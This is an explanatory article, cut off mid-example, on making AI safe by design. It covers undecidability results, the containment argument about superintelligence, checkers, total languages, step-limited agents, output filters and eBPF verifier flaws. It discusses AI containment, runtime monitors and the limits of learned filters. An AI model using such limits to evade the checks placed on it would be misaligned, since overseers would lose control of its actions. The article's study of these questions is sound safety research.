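# Making AI systems safe by design instead of checking arbitrary programs

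## Why no checker works for every program, and what remains possible

Safety by design, in AI, means building a system so that its makers can prove it will not do certain harmful things, or so that it lacks the means to do them. No software can serve as a universal checker that reads any program, including an AI system, and correctly reports whether running it is safe. Mathematicians proved this in the 1950s, building on work from the 1930s, and the proof holds however clever the checker is and however fast its computer runs.

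The result concerns arbitrary programs, meaning any program at all. It still allows proofs about a particular program or a restricted class of programs, and engineers produce both. Much of the dispute over whether anyone can guarantee the safety of advanced AI depends on this difference.

### The halting problem

A program given some input either finishes or runs forever. The halting problem is to determine which, for every program and every input. It is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always stops with the correct answer. The proof usually uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape and can compute anything that a program in an ordinary language can.

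*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard argument. Suppose a procedure *H* could decide whether any program halts on a given input. We could then write a program *q* that takes the text of a program *p* as input and runs *H* to determine whether *p* halts when given its own text. If *H* outputs yes, *q* loops forever, and if *H* outputs no, *q* stops. When given its own text, *q* would therefore halt if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

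Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in it and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing proved that related problems are undecidable, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

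Undecidability applies to an infinite family of cases. A single program on a single input either halts or doesn't, and someone may well be able to prove which. But the halting problem can be undecidable even for a single program if its input can vary. A universal machine, for example, is one program that reads the text of any other program and runs it, so deciding which of its inputs make it halt is as hard as the general halting problem. Even when every line of a program is known, its behavior can therefore be as hard to predict as that of programs in general if it runs whatever code it receives.

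### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed, in a 1951 doctoral thesis and a 1953 paper, that almost every other question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, like halting. Rice's theorem states that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. A semantic property depends on what a program does when run, not on how its text looks, so two programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs must either both have it or both lack it. For example, whether a program ever returns a negative number is a semantic question. A simple search can tell whether a program contains an if-statement, because that question is about the program's text.

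The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. Call the property *P*, and let *loop* be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose *loop* lacks *P*. (If it has *P*, argue about the opposite property, since a checker for one becomes a checker for the other by swapping its answers.) Some other program *b* has *P*. To learn whether a program *a* halts on an input *i*, write a new program *t* that works as follows on any input *n*:

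1. Run *a* on *i* and throw the result away.
2. Run *b* on *n* and return what it returns.

If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* does exactly what *b* does, so it has *P*. If *a* runs forever, *t* never reaches its second step, behaves like *loop*, and lacks *P*. With a checker for *P*, we could therefore determine whether *a* halts on *i* by writing *t* and giving its text to the checker, without ever running *t*. No procedure can determine this for every *a* and *i*, so no checker for *P* exists.

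Because real computers have finite memory, one can in principle decide whether a program halts by waiting, but the wait can be impractically long. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. One kilobyte of memory already allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) classifies the question for one fixed finite system as decidable but, in the worst case, PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A guarantee that must hold for all finite systems at once is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot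 proved in 1950.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Safety looks like the sort of property that Rice's theorem covers, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) based an argument about AI on the theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They suppose that someone can express, in a precise programming language, control strategies that guarantee it harms no human, and then work out what those strategies would have to compute.

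They define two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) takes a program *R* and its input *D*, which stands for the state of the world, and returns true if running *R* on *D* would harm humans. Control(*R*, *D*) calls Harm, stops the run if the answer is true and allows it otherwise. Containing a superintelligence means having a working Control, and that requires a working Harm. To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct a third program out of an arbitrary Turing machine *T* and an input *I*:

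```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is an explicit routine that does harm in a finite time. The first line of HaltHarm harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. Anyone who could compute Harm for every program could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and solve the halting problem, so the harming problem is undecidable. This is the proof of Rice's theorem with HarmHumans in place of *b*.

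The theorem concerns all programs, and a superintelligent machine would be only one of them. To apply the theorem to that machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that, because the program and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, the machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and its inputs must include everything a universal machine can run. From this they conclude that containment is incomputable. Their conclusion about AI depends as much on this assumption as on the theorem, and the assumption describes a way someone might build a machine, which is not mathematically necessary.

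Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification as a way around this limit. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and having a machine check the proof. They accept that this works for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but reject it for superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language (one able to express any computation), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think a machine would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This judgement about which machines would be useful may be right, but unlike their theorem, it has not been proven.

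*On Controllability of AI* (2020) noted this limit early, although it also holds that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. It says the proof succeeds, "but only for arbitrary programs".

### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge focused on this limit in its reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published on 25 February 2021. Press reports had presented the original paper as refuting the whole idea of designing complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER pointed out that if this were right, it would also rule out formal verification, which has long been used successfully, for example to guarantee that an operating system is implemented correctly.

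CSER's first counterexample is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it will do, which is consistent with Rice's theorem because the theorem rules out only a procedure that works on every program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers reason every day about specific pieces of code, and they can write the code to make that reasoning easier.

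CSER also challenges the assumption about universal machines, arguing that an AI system "could be in principle engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines". It says that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and that a system good at solving them would choose routines likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that people could carry out any program by hand, but the ones they actually carry out follow some logic. This comparison is less reassuring than the one with Pythagoras because, as CSER admits, people are hard to predict, but CSER argues that designers can make programs more transparent than people are.

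CSER concedes that its argument rebuts only the claim that prediction is impossible in principle, and that it does not show anyone will manage to predict a given AI system in practice. Programs can be very complex and can have unintended consequences, which CSER calls a great potential source of risk.

Small Turing machines show how far we can get by checking particular programs instead of all programs. The Busy Beaver value S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before it halts, starting from a tape of zeros. No procedure computes S(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, we could use it to solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never halt. Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty of containment, and noted that about 40 machines with five states seemed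 to run forever, although nobody had proved it.

An online collaboration, most of its contributors outside academia, has since settled all of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof lists 181,385,789 machines and establishes whether each one halts. Coq, software that checks each step of a formal argument, has confirmed the proof. No universal method can exist, so the collaborators wrote many specialised procedures, each good at one family of machines, and proved the remaining 13 machines individually. One of the 13 enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

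With one more state, six in all, 1,303 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*. One of them is Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a question like the Collatz problem, which is about where a number ends up if one keeps changing it by the same rule: if it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. CSER had written that it takes deliberate effort to make a program unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult; it turned up in an exhaustive list of very short programs. CSER's remark still holds as a description of engineering, because engineers do not pick their programs from such lists, and Antihydra may still have a proof one day. But Antihydra does show that a short program can be hard to understand.

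Some slightly larger machines encode famous mathematical problems. A machine with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A machine with 744 states halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, so the 744-state machine never halts. People have therefore proved something about a particular program, as CSER said was possible, but it took one of the hardest proofs in mathematics. A developer who wants a proof of safety with manageable effort has to choose a program whose structure is much easier to reason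 about.

### Sound checkers and complete checkers

Many people still need to check programs they did not write, and Rice's theorem limits how well they can do it. A checker is sound if it never accepts an unsafe program, and complete if it accepts every safe one. For any property the theorem covers, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish on all programs. According to University of Maryland lecture slides, the designer of an analysis tool must therefore accept runs that never end, false alarms, or missed errors.

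A checker can easily be sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. One that rejects every program is sound, and one that accepts every program is complete. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer adds in *Soundness and Completeness* that the meaning of both terms depends on what the checker is for. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that some code can never run. If the tool only advises programmers about style, the mistake is a false alarm, which is a failure of completeness. If a compiler deletes the code because of the report, the mistake breaks a working program, which is a failure of soundness.

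When safety is at stake, Meyer prefers to give up completeness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. The compiler for the programming language Rust works this way. The Rust Book, an introduction to the language, explains that the compiler may reject a correct program if it cannot establish that the program obeys the rules on memory use. The book gives the halting problem as the best-known example of a property that no analysis of code can detect. Rejecting a correct program inconveniences the programmer, but users can trust what the compiler accepts. For such cases, Rust also has a type, RefCell, that postpones the check until the program runs.

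Refusing safe programs also makes a checker less useful. Meyer's golden rule is that "false alarms kill an analyzer", since people stop reading its warnings. He proposes measuring precision as *c* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the number of real violations the tool reports and *f* is the number of false alarms. Communications of the ACM's *Large-Scale Sound and Precise Program Analysis* gives the example of a tool that issues 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are genuine bugs. Its precision is one per cent, and few programmers would tolerate it. The same commentary notes that some tools for finding bugs in large bodies of C code are neither sound nor complete, on the view that finding any bug is worthwhile. That is reasonable for debugging, but a lack of warnings from such a tool does not show that the program is safe.

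In practice, a sound checker has a third answer besides "safe" and "unsafe". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes procedures from the Busy Beaver project that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. A procedure returns UNKNOWN when it can't decide whether the machine halts, and the case then goes to another method or a person.

More time would not remove the need for that third answer. Suppose a checker eventually accepted every safe program, never accepted an unsafe one, and might run forever on the unsafe ones. We could run it on HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) while running *T* on *I* in a sealed computer. If *T* halts, the sealed run will show it. If *T* never halts, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) is safe and the checker will eventually accept it. Either way, we would learn whether *T* halts, which no program can determine in every case. So even a checker with unlimited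 time must miss some safe programs or accept some unsafe ones.

A checker that relies on proofs cannot accept some safe programs. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. Suppose a program runs this machine and then executes a harmful instruction. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine never halts, so the program never reaches the instruction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so a checker that accepts only what ZF can prove will never accept this program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a different argument to show a related limit, that no fixed sound verifier can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases pass a certain complexity. The paper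 recommends moving to proof-based verification. Requiring proofs does not remove the limit, since some safe programs will still have no proof, but a supplier who knows the rules can avoid those programs.

The 2021 theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues concerns controllers that allow a run if and only if it is harmless, and so must be both sound and complete. Their proof does not rule out a controller that stops every harmful run and some harmless ones as well. They write that, in the best case, a small but positive rate of error will remain when deciding whether a machine is harmful. All of those errors can be needless refusals. How many refusals people would tolerate from a useful system is a practical question that computability theory does not answer.

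### Three routes

Developers can restrict themselves to a language or a class of models for which a checker can always finish with the right answer. They can also prove that a particular program is safe, with its author supplying the proof or the structure that makes a proof possible. Even Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that no algorithm can certify general AI once and for all, accepts that a fixed system can be verified at a given moment.

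The remaining option is to restrict what a running system can do, whatever its program computes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient (2026)*, a position paper from November, also uses the 2021 result to argue against monitoring, because whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime for sufficiently expressive systems. That holds for a monitor that must foresee everything an action will lead to. But HaltHarm causes harm only by calling HarmHumans, so a gate that refuses this call makes it harmless for every *T* and *I*, and nobody needs to know whether *T* halts. Outside the proof, harmful operations are not labelled this way, so a gate protects only against those on its list of operations to refuse.

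## Restricting programs to a class that can be checked

A developer can get around Rice's theorem by building only programs of a kind that some checker can handle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose doing this for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They start with a finite set of components, each proven to have the desired property, and a finite set of operations for combining them, each proven to preserve it. Any system built this way then has the property too. There are infinitely many such systems, and none has to be checked individually.

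Melo and colleagues express the desired property with a judge function J(*i*, *o*), which takes an input *i* and the system's output *o* and returns true if the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if J returns true for its output on every input. They also require every system to halt, because J cannot be evaluated without an output.

### Networks, loops and step counters

A feed-forward neural network always halts. It passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, each of which multiplies numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sums. The amount of computation depends on the size of the network, not on the input values. Each layer halts, so any finite stack of layers halts too. In the scheme of Melo and colleagues, the layer is the component proved to halt, and stacking is the operation that preserves halting.

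A language model generates text in a loop. It computes one token (a word or part of a word), appends it to the text and runs again, until it produces a special token that marks the end. The computation doesn't guarantee that this token will ever appear, so deployed systems also stop after a maximum number of tokens. An AI agent adds a second loop around the first. A program calls the model, carries out the action the model outputs, such as running a command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. If this outer loop ends only when the model outputs a message that the task is complete, it may never end.

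A step counter restores the guarantee. The program around the model sets the counter to *N*, subtracts one on every pass and enters a final state when the counter reaches zero. No later input may take the system out of that state. If each call produces at most *K* tokens, the network runs at most *N* × *K* times. The agent's tools must finish too, so every command it issues needs its own time limit. Melo and colleagues suggest that a system should halt within about 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than 2 to the power of a million. At a billion steps per second, 2⁸⁰ steps would still take about 38 million years, so a practical limit has to be far lower.

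Melo and colleagues also describe building the limit into the system's objective. The system would maximise U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*), where R is the reward for reaching state *s* and C is a cost that rises with running time *t* until it exceeds every possible reward. A system that maximised U would eventually do best by stopping. This is a weaker guarantee than a counter outside the model, which works whatever the model computes. The objective limits running time only if the system maximises U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers wrote down is the problem the paper set out to solve.

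### The cost of checking every input

If a system always halts and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each output. For 20 bits that means 1,048,576 runs, which a computer can do quickly for a small network. For 64 bits, the runs would take about 585 years at a billion per second. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel has 6,272 bits, so there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. Melo and colleagues accept that this makes alignment decidable but intractable. They point to methods that divide the inputs into regions on which the network behaves linearly, which are among several ways to check a network that need less computation.

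The fixed input length matters as much as the halting. Melo and colleagues write that ensuring a system halts also makes its other properties decidable, but this is false if inputs can be arbitrarily large. For any Turing machine *T*, we can write a program that receives a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps and calls HarmHumans, the harmful routine from the 2021 containment argument, if *T* has halted by then. This program always halts, and it is harmless for every *n* if and only if *T* never halts, so no checker can give the right answer for every program of this form. If the program accepts only values of *n* up to a million, a checker can try them all.

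An agent's input includes everything its tools return during the run. An agent that takes 100 steps and reads 1,000 8-bit characters at each step can receive any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of results. A step counter keeps this number finite, but there are still far too many cases to try them all.

### Replacing bad outputs with a safe default

Melo and colleagues have a method that needs less computation because it doesn't search through the inputs. They run the model *M* on the input and apply J to the result. If the result satisfies J, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a default output known to satisfy J for that input. These two cases are the whole proof that the combined system satisfies J on every input. The method works for any *M* that halts, including one that nobody understands.

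For example, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat might output 1.3, which is not a valid probability. Adding a final step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees an output between 0 and 1. This doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate, and the network can still give a picture of a dog a probability of 0.99.

Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is defining J, which must halt and must reject every output that would do harm. J can also use only the input and the output. If the output is a program that someone will run, checking it raises the halting problem again, and J can at best reject any program it cannot show to be safe. Real filters of this kind, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are trained models. Melo and colleagues note that learned filters may fail on inputs unlike their training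 data and come with no guarantee.

The approach also assumes that a safe default output is available. Melo and colleagues require that J approve at least one output for every input, but somebody still has to find that output. Refusing to answer is usually a safe default for a chatbot, but for a car on a motorway, stopping dead may be worse than the action J rejected. J also approves outputs one at a time, and actions that are acceptable individually can do harm together, so an agent needs checks over sequences of actions as well.

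### The objection from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not make verification possible. The argument rests on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures (finite collections of objects with relations between them). For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of the machine, from its starting tape to a halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if the machine halts, so such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system able to modify itself would need a safety guarantee of this kind, across all finite hardware configurations, because its next configuration could be any of them.

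The theorem is correct, but Melo and colleagues do not need what it rules out. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety remains decidable for any one fixed system. Checking it can still take far too long, as with chess, which is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. Melo and colleagues had already conceded this.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows proofs about infinitely many finite systems at once, because it only rules out a procedure that works for every sentence. For example, a single proof shows that every finite, non-empty set of objects in a strict order has a first member. Another shows, by induction on how the stack is built, that every finite stack of network layers halts. Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's concerns the arbitrary case, but a designer can choose which sentence to prove.

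The objection is stronger for systems that change themselves without restriction, since a change may take them outside the class the proof covers. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the paper's theorem about self-modification may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but regards the lost capacity for self-improvement as the drawback of that restriction.

### Languages in which every program finishes

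Programming languages have used this kind of restriction for decades. In a total language, every program finishes on every input. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, showed how a compiler could enforce this with simple rules about the program's text. The main rule is that a function may call itself only on a part of its own argument. A function that adds up the numbers in a tree is an example:

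```
size(empty)             = 0
size(node(n, x, y))     = n + size(x) + size(y)
```

The two inner calls apply to the branches *x* and *y*, which are parts of the original tree. The tree is finite, so the calls must eventually stop. The compiler can check the rule by reading the definition, so Rice's theorem does not prevent the check. The language also requires basic operations to always return something, so Turner sets 0/0 to 0, and it bans certain self-referring data types that would allow endless computation.

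The compiler also rejects many functions that do finish. A fast way to compute *x* to the power *n* repeatedly halves *n*, and Turner's rule forbids this because it treats *n* as built from *n* − 1, not *n*/2. Turner rewrites the function to work through the binary digits of *n*, dropping one digit with each call. In Turner's experience, about 80 per cent of ordinary algorithms already follow the rule, and many others can be rewritten to follow it without becoming slower. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was hard to express naturally. Any algorithm with a known limit on its running time can also be made to follow the rule by giving the function an extra number equal to the limit and counting down from it, which Turner calls a sledge-hammer approach. The agent's step counter works the same way.

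These languages can still express a great deal. Turner's includes Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that early definitions of recursion could not capture it:

```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

In every recursive call of Ackermann's function, either the first argument gets smaller, or it stays the same and the second gets smaller. Paulson (2022), in *Fun with Ackermann's function*, reports that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL automatically detects that this definition terminates. All existing automatic termination tools fail on a related set of rewriting rules, although Isabelle/HOL allows a very simple proof that they terminate.

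Guaranteeing that a program terminates does not usefully limit how long it runs. A(4, 2) is a number with 19,729 digits, and a computer that follows the equations will never reach it in practice. Tighter restrictions can also limit running time. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Types or, Life without CONS* studies programs that may read lists but not build new ones. If their functions also cannot take other functions as arguments, these programs solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

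Turner accepts that a total language must leave out some terminating programs, including its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language. Suppose the language contained an interpreter, run(*p*, *n*), which returns the result of program number *p* on input *n*. We could then write g(*n*) = run(*n*, *n*) + 1 in it, and g would have some number *k*. Then g(*k*) = run(*k*, *k*) + 1 = g(*k*) + 1, which is impossible. Losing the interpreter is partly a benefit for safety, because interpreters are hard to predict. A program in a total language can still run outside code for a fixed number of steps.

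Turner shows how a total language can express programs that are supposed to run indefinitely, such as operating systems and servers. He separates data, which is finite, from codata, which may go on forever, such as a stream of responses to requests. Each response must arrive after finitely many steps, even if the stream never ends. *Total Functional Programming* (2004) keeps this separation. The separation suggests a looser rule for agents than the one Melo and colleagues propose. An agent could run indefinitely, provided it finishes computing each action, so that a judge always has something to assess.

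A total language guarantees only that every program finishes. If the language has a HarmHumans routine, it is easy to write the program that runs *T* for *n* steps and then may call HarmHumans, and no checker can determine for every *T* whether that program is harmless. For properties other than termination, programmers still need proofs or a further restriction. Turner argues that such proofs are much simpler in a total language, because ordinary algebra and induction apply when no expression can run forever. In a conventional language, even *e* − *e* = 0 can fail, because computing *e* may never end.

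### Types that rule out memory errors

Type systems rule out other kinds of errors by restricting which programs are allowed. A type records what sort of value an expression produces, such as a number, text or a memory address. The compiler checks each operation against the types of its inputs, so it rejects a program that tries to use an arbitrary number as a memory address.

Two theorems normally justify such a system. The first, progress, is that a program that passes the check has either finished or can take another step without committing an excluded error. The second, preservation, is that the program still passes the check after any step. Being well typed is therefore an invariant (it holds at the start and every step preserves it), and no run can reach an excluded error. The language's designers prove both theorems once for all programs, and the compiler then only needs to check the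 types in each new program.

Rust applies this approach to memory. Every value has one owner, the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope, and the compiler rejects code that could use a reference after that point. This rules out one of the most common sources of security holes in C without having to predict what the program will compute. Array positions are harder to check in advance because programs often calculate them as they run. Rust generally checks them at that point and stops the program if a position lies outside the array. Rust also allows blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for upholding some of the rules, so the guarantee depends on those blocks being correct. Researchers have since applied type systems to the permissions of AI agents.

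### Checking ranges in the Linux kernel

Linux's eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance. A memory error in one of these programs could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so before the kernel runs a program, a checker called the eBPF verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and always finishes.

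The checker uses abstract interpretation. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on actual values. For example, if the description is "between 2 and 6" and the program adds 10, the new description is "between 12 and 16". The rule for each operation must be sound, meaning that the new description includes every result the operation could produce from a value in the old one. The new description may also include impossible results, which lead to false alarms.

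The checker narrows its description of a value when the program tests that value. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, if a program tests whether an unknown value is above 8, the checker records a minimum of 9 on the path where it is and a maximum of 8 on the other. The checker follows the possible paths but skips one when it has already accepted a more general description at the same instruction. It rejects programs that would require it to examine more than a set number of instructions.

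A safe program can fail a simplified checker that tracks only ranges. Suppose an array has two entries, at positions 0 and 1, and *r* is an unknown whole number. AND compares two numbers in binary and keeps only the digits that are 1 in both. So *r* AND 1 is the last binary digit of *r*, and *r* AND 3 is the number formed by its last two digits.

| Position in the array | Values it can really take | Range the checker computes | Result |
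|---|---|---|---|
| *r* AND 1 | 0, 1 | 0 to 1 | accepted |
| (*r* × *r*) AND 3 | 0, 1 | 0 to 3 | rejected |
| (*r* × *s*) AND 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 to 3 | rejected |
| ((*r* × *r*) AND 3) AND 1 | 0, 1 | 0 to 1 | accepted |

The second position is always safe. AND 3 gives the remainder when *r* × *r* is divided by 4. If *r* is even, it equals 2*k* for some integer *k*, and its square, 4*k*², leaves remainder 0. If *r* is odd, it equals 2*k* + 1, and its square, 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, leaves remainder 1. But the checker has no range for *r*, and so none for *r* × *r*, so it can determine only that the result of AND 3 is from 0 to 3.

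The third row shows why a better rule for multiplication would not help. With two independent unknowns *r* and *s*, the position can really be 2 or 3, for instance when *r* is 1 and *s* is 3. A rule that receives only a separate description of each factor gets the same information when the two factors are equal, so it must allow for 2 and 3 in that case too. The descriptions don't record that the factors are equal. *Keel* (2026) attributes rejections of safe eBPF programs to this weakness, and specialists call the verifier's descriptions non-relational.

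In the fourth row, the programmer has added an operation that never changes the result but lets the checker establish the range. A test that skips the array access when the position is above 1 would also work. Both add a little running time, as do the rewrites that Turner's language requires.

### Errors in the eBPF checker

The kernel's real checker tracks more than one range, partly because an early version had a dangerous bug. A computer can read the same 64 bits as an unsigned number, which is never negative, or as a signed number, which may be. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) describes how the checker in Linux 4.9, from 2016, kept a single minimum and maximum for both readings. In Yu's example, a program tests an unknown value once as unsigned, after which the checker set the minimum to 0, and once as signed, after which it set the maximum to 1. The checker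 therefore accepted the value as an offset into a block of memory. But −8 passes both tests, because it is very large when read as unsigned and below 1 when read as signed, so the program could write to memory 8 bytes before the block.

Linux 4.14, released in 2017, rejects this program because it keeps separate ranges for the two readings. The current checker keeps five descriptions of each value: signed and unsigned ranges for all 64 bits, the same for the lower 32 bits, and a record of each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Every extra description lets the checker accept more safe programs but also adds rules that can be wrong.

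Researchers have proved many of these rules sound. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) did this for arithmetic on the record of bits and supplied a new multiplication rule, which the kernel adopted. A rule from *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) replaced it in Linux 6.18. These proofs cover parts of the checker. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found no comprehensive formal study of whether the whole checker was sound, and attributed this to its many features and how quickly its code changes. A separate tool, Agni, has since proved the rules for arithmetic and conditional jumps sound up to Linux 7.1-rc1, a 2026 test version.

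Even these proofs did not reveal a fault that affected Linux for more than three years. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) traces it to paths that no run can take. Suppose the record of bits shows that a value is exactly 15, while its recorded range is 0 to 15. The program then tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the checker used only the range, so it followed the path where the answer is yes and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. When it combined this with the record of bits, it raised the minimum to 15 and got a range from 15 to 10, which is impossible. It then reset the range to "anything" and continued along the path instead of abandoning it, so it could reject the program for an error in code that never runs.

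The soundness proofs did not cover this case because they concern the values a program can have at each point. An impossible path has no such values, so every rule is trivially sound there. The fault made the checker reject safe programs rather than accept unsafe ones. In one incident, valid programs from the networking software Cilium failed the check after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of servers lost its connections.

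Vishwanathan and colleagues fix the fault by testing whether any number fits all five descriptions at once. This is difficult because the record of bits can leave gaps between possible numbers. For example, a four-bit number whose middle bits are 1 and 0 must be 4, 5, 12 or 13. None of these is in the range from 7 to 9, but comparing that range with only the smallest and largest possibilities, 4 and 13, would miss the conflict. Their method jumps from 7 to the next number that fits the bits, 12. Since 12 is above 9, no number fits both descriptions, and the checker can drop the path. They proved the jump correct with Lean and with Z3, an automatic solver, and the kernel's maintainers have adopted it. The full test adds an average of 1.48 per cent to the checking time.

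A sound checker would still accept programs with errors it was not built to detect. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a system that automatically rewrites eBPF programs in Rust, lists nine classes of bug that pass the Linux checker. Using the language model Claude Opus 4.6, the system found and fixed nine bugs in real programs, and the developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. One program filled only part of a buffer before passing all of it on, so the rest contained old data from kernel memory. When commands were short, every event the researchers observed included values that looked like kernel addresses, which are useful to attackers. The checker allowed this because a deliberate policy lets privileged monitoring programs read memory they have not written. Some of the other classes of bug do violate memory safety.

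The checker's verdict also applies only to the program as the user submitted it. The kernel then usually translates the program into the processor's own instructions, and an error in this translation can make a correctly checked program unsafe. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) notes that earlier work found subtle errors in such translation.

Programmers are more familiar with the problem of rejections they cannot explain. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) finds that the error message marks where the checker stopped, which can be far from where it lost the information it needed. In the squared-index example, the message would point to the array access, although the checker lost the information at the multiplication. With a tool that locates the real point of loss, a language model could repair 38 of 75 programs on the first attempt, up from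 22. The kernel's own checker accepted all of those repairs, so nobody had to trust the model or the tool.

A checker rejects some correct programs because it cannot find the proof that they are correct. The proof that a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, for example, takes two lines, and checking those lines is much easier than discovering them. *Keel*, like related work, keeps the existing checker and requires a proof from the program's author only where the checker fails.

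## Programs that arrive with a proof of their safety

Programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code is safe, and a recipient can ask them to write that reason out as a formal proof. Necula and Lee (1996) called a program delivered with such a proof "proof-carrying code" in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They tried the idea on small programs that users load into the core of an operating system, the same kind of program that Linux's eBPF checker examines.

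### From a safety policy to a checked proof

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. Its precondition states what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program, and its proof rules state which steps a proof may take. The policy also includes a condition generator, a program that reads the submitted code and outputs a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.

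In one of Necula and Lee's examples, an operating system keeps two words of memory for each user, a tag and a data word. The user's program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the program starts, register *r0* holds the address of the tag, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. This program adds one to the data if the tag allows it:

```
1  r1 = r0 + 8
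2  r0 = memory[r0 + 8]      (the data)
3  r2 = memory[r1 - 8]      (the tag)
4  r0 = r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to line 7
6  memory[r1] = r0
7  return
```

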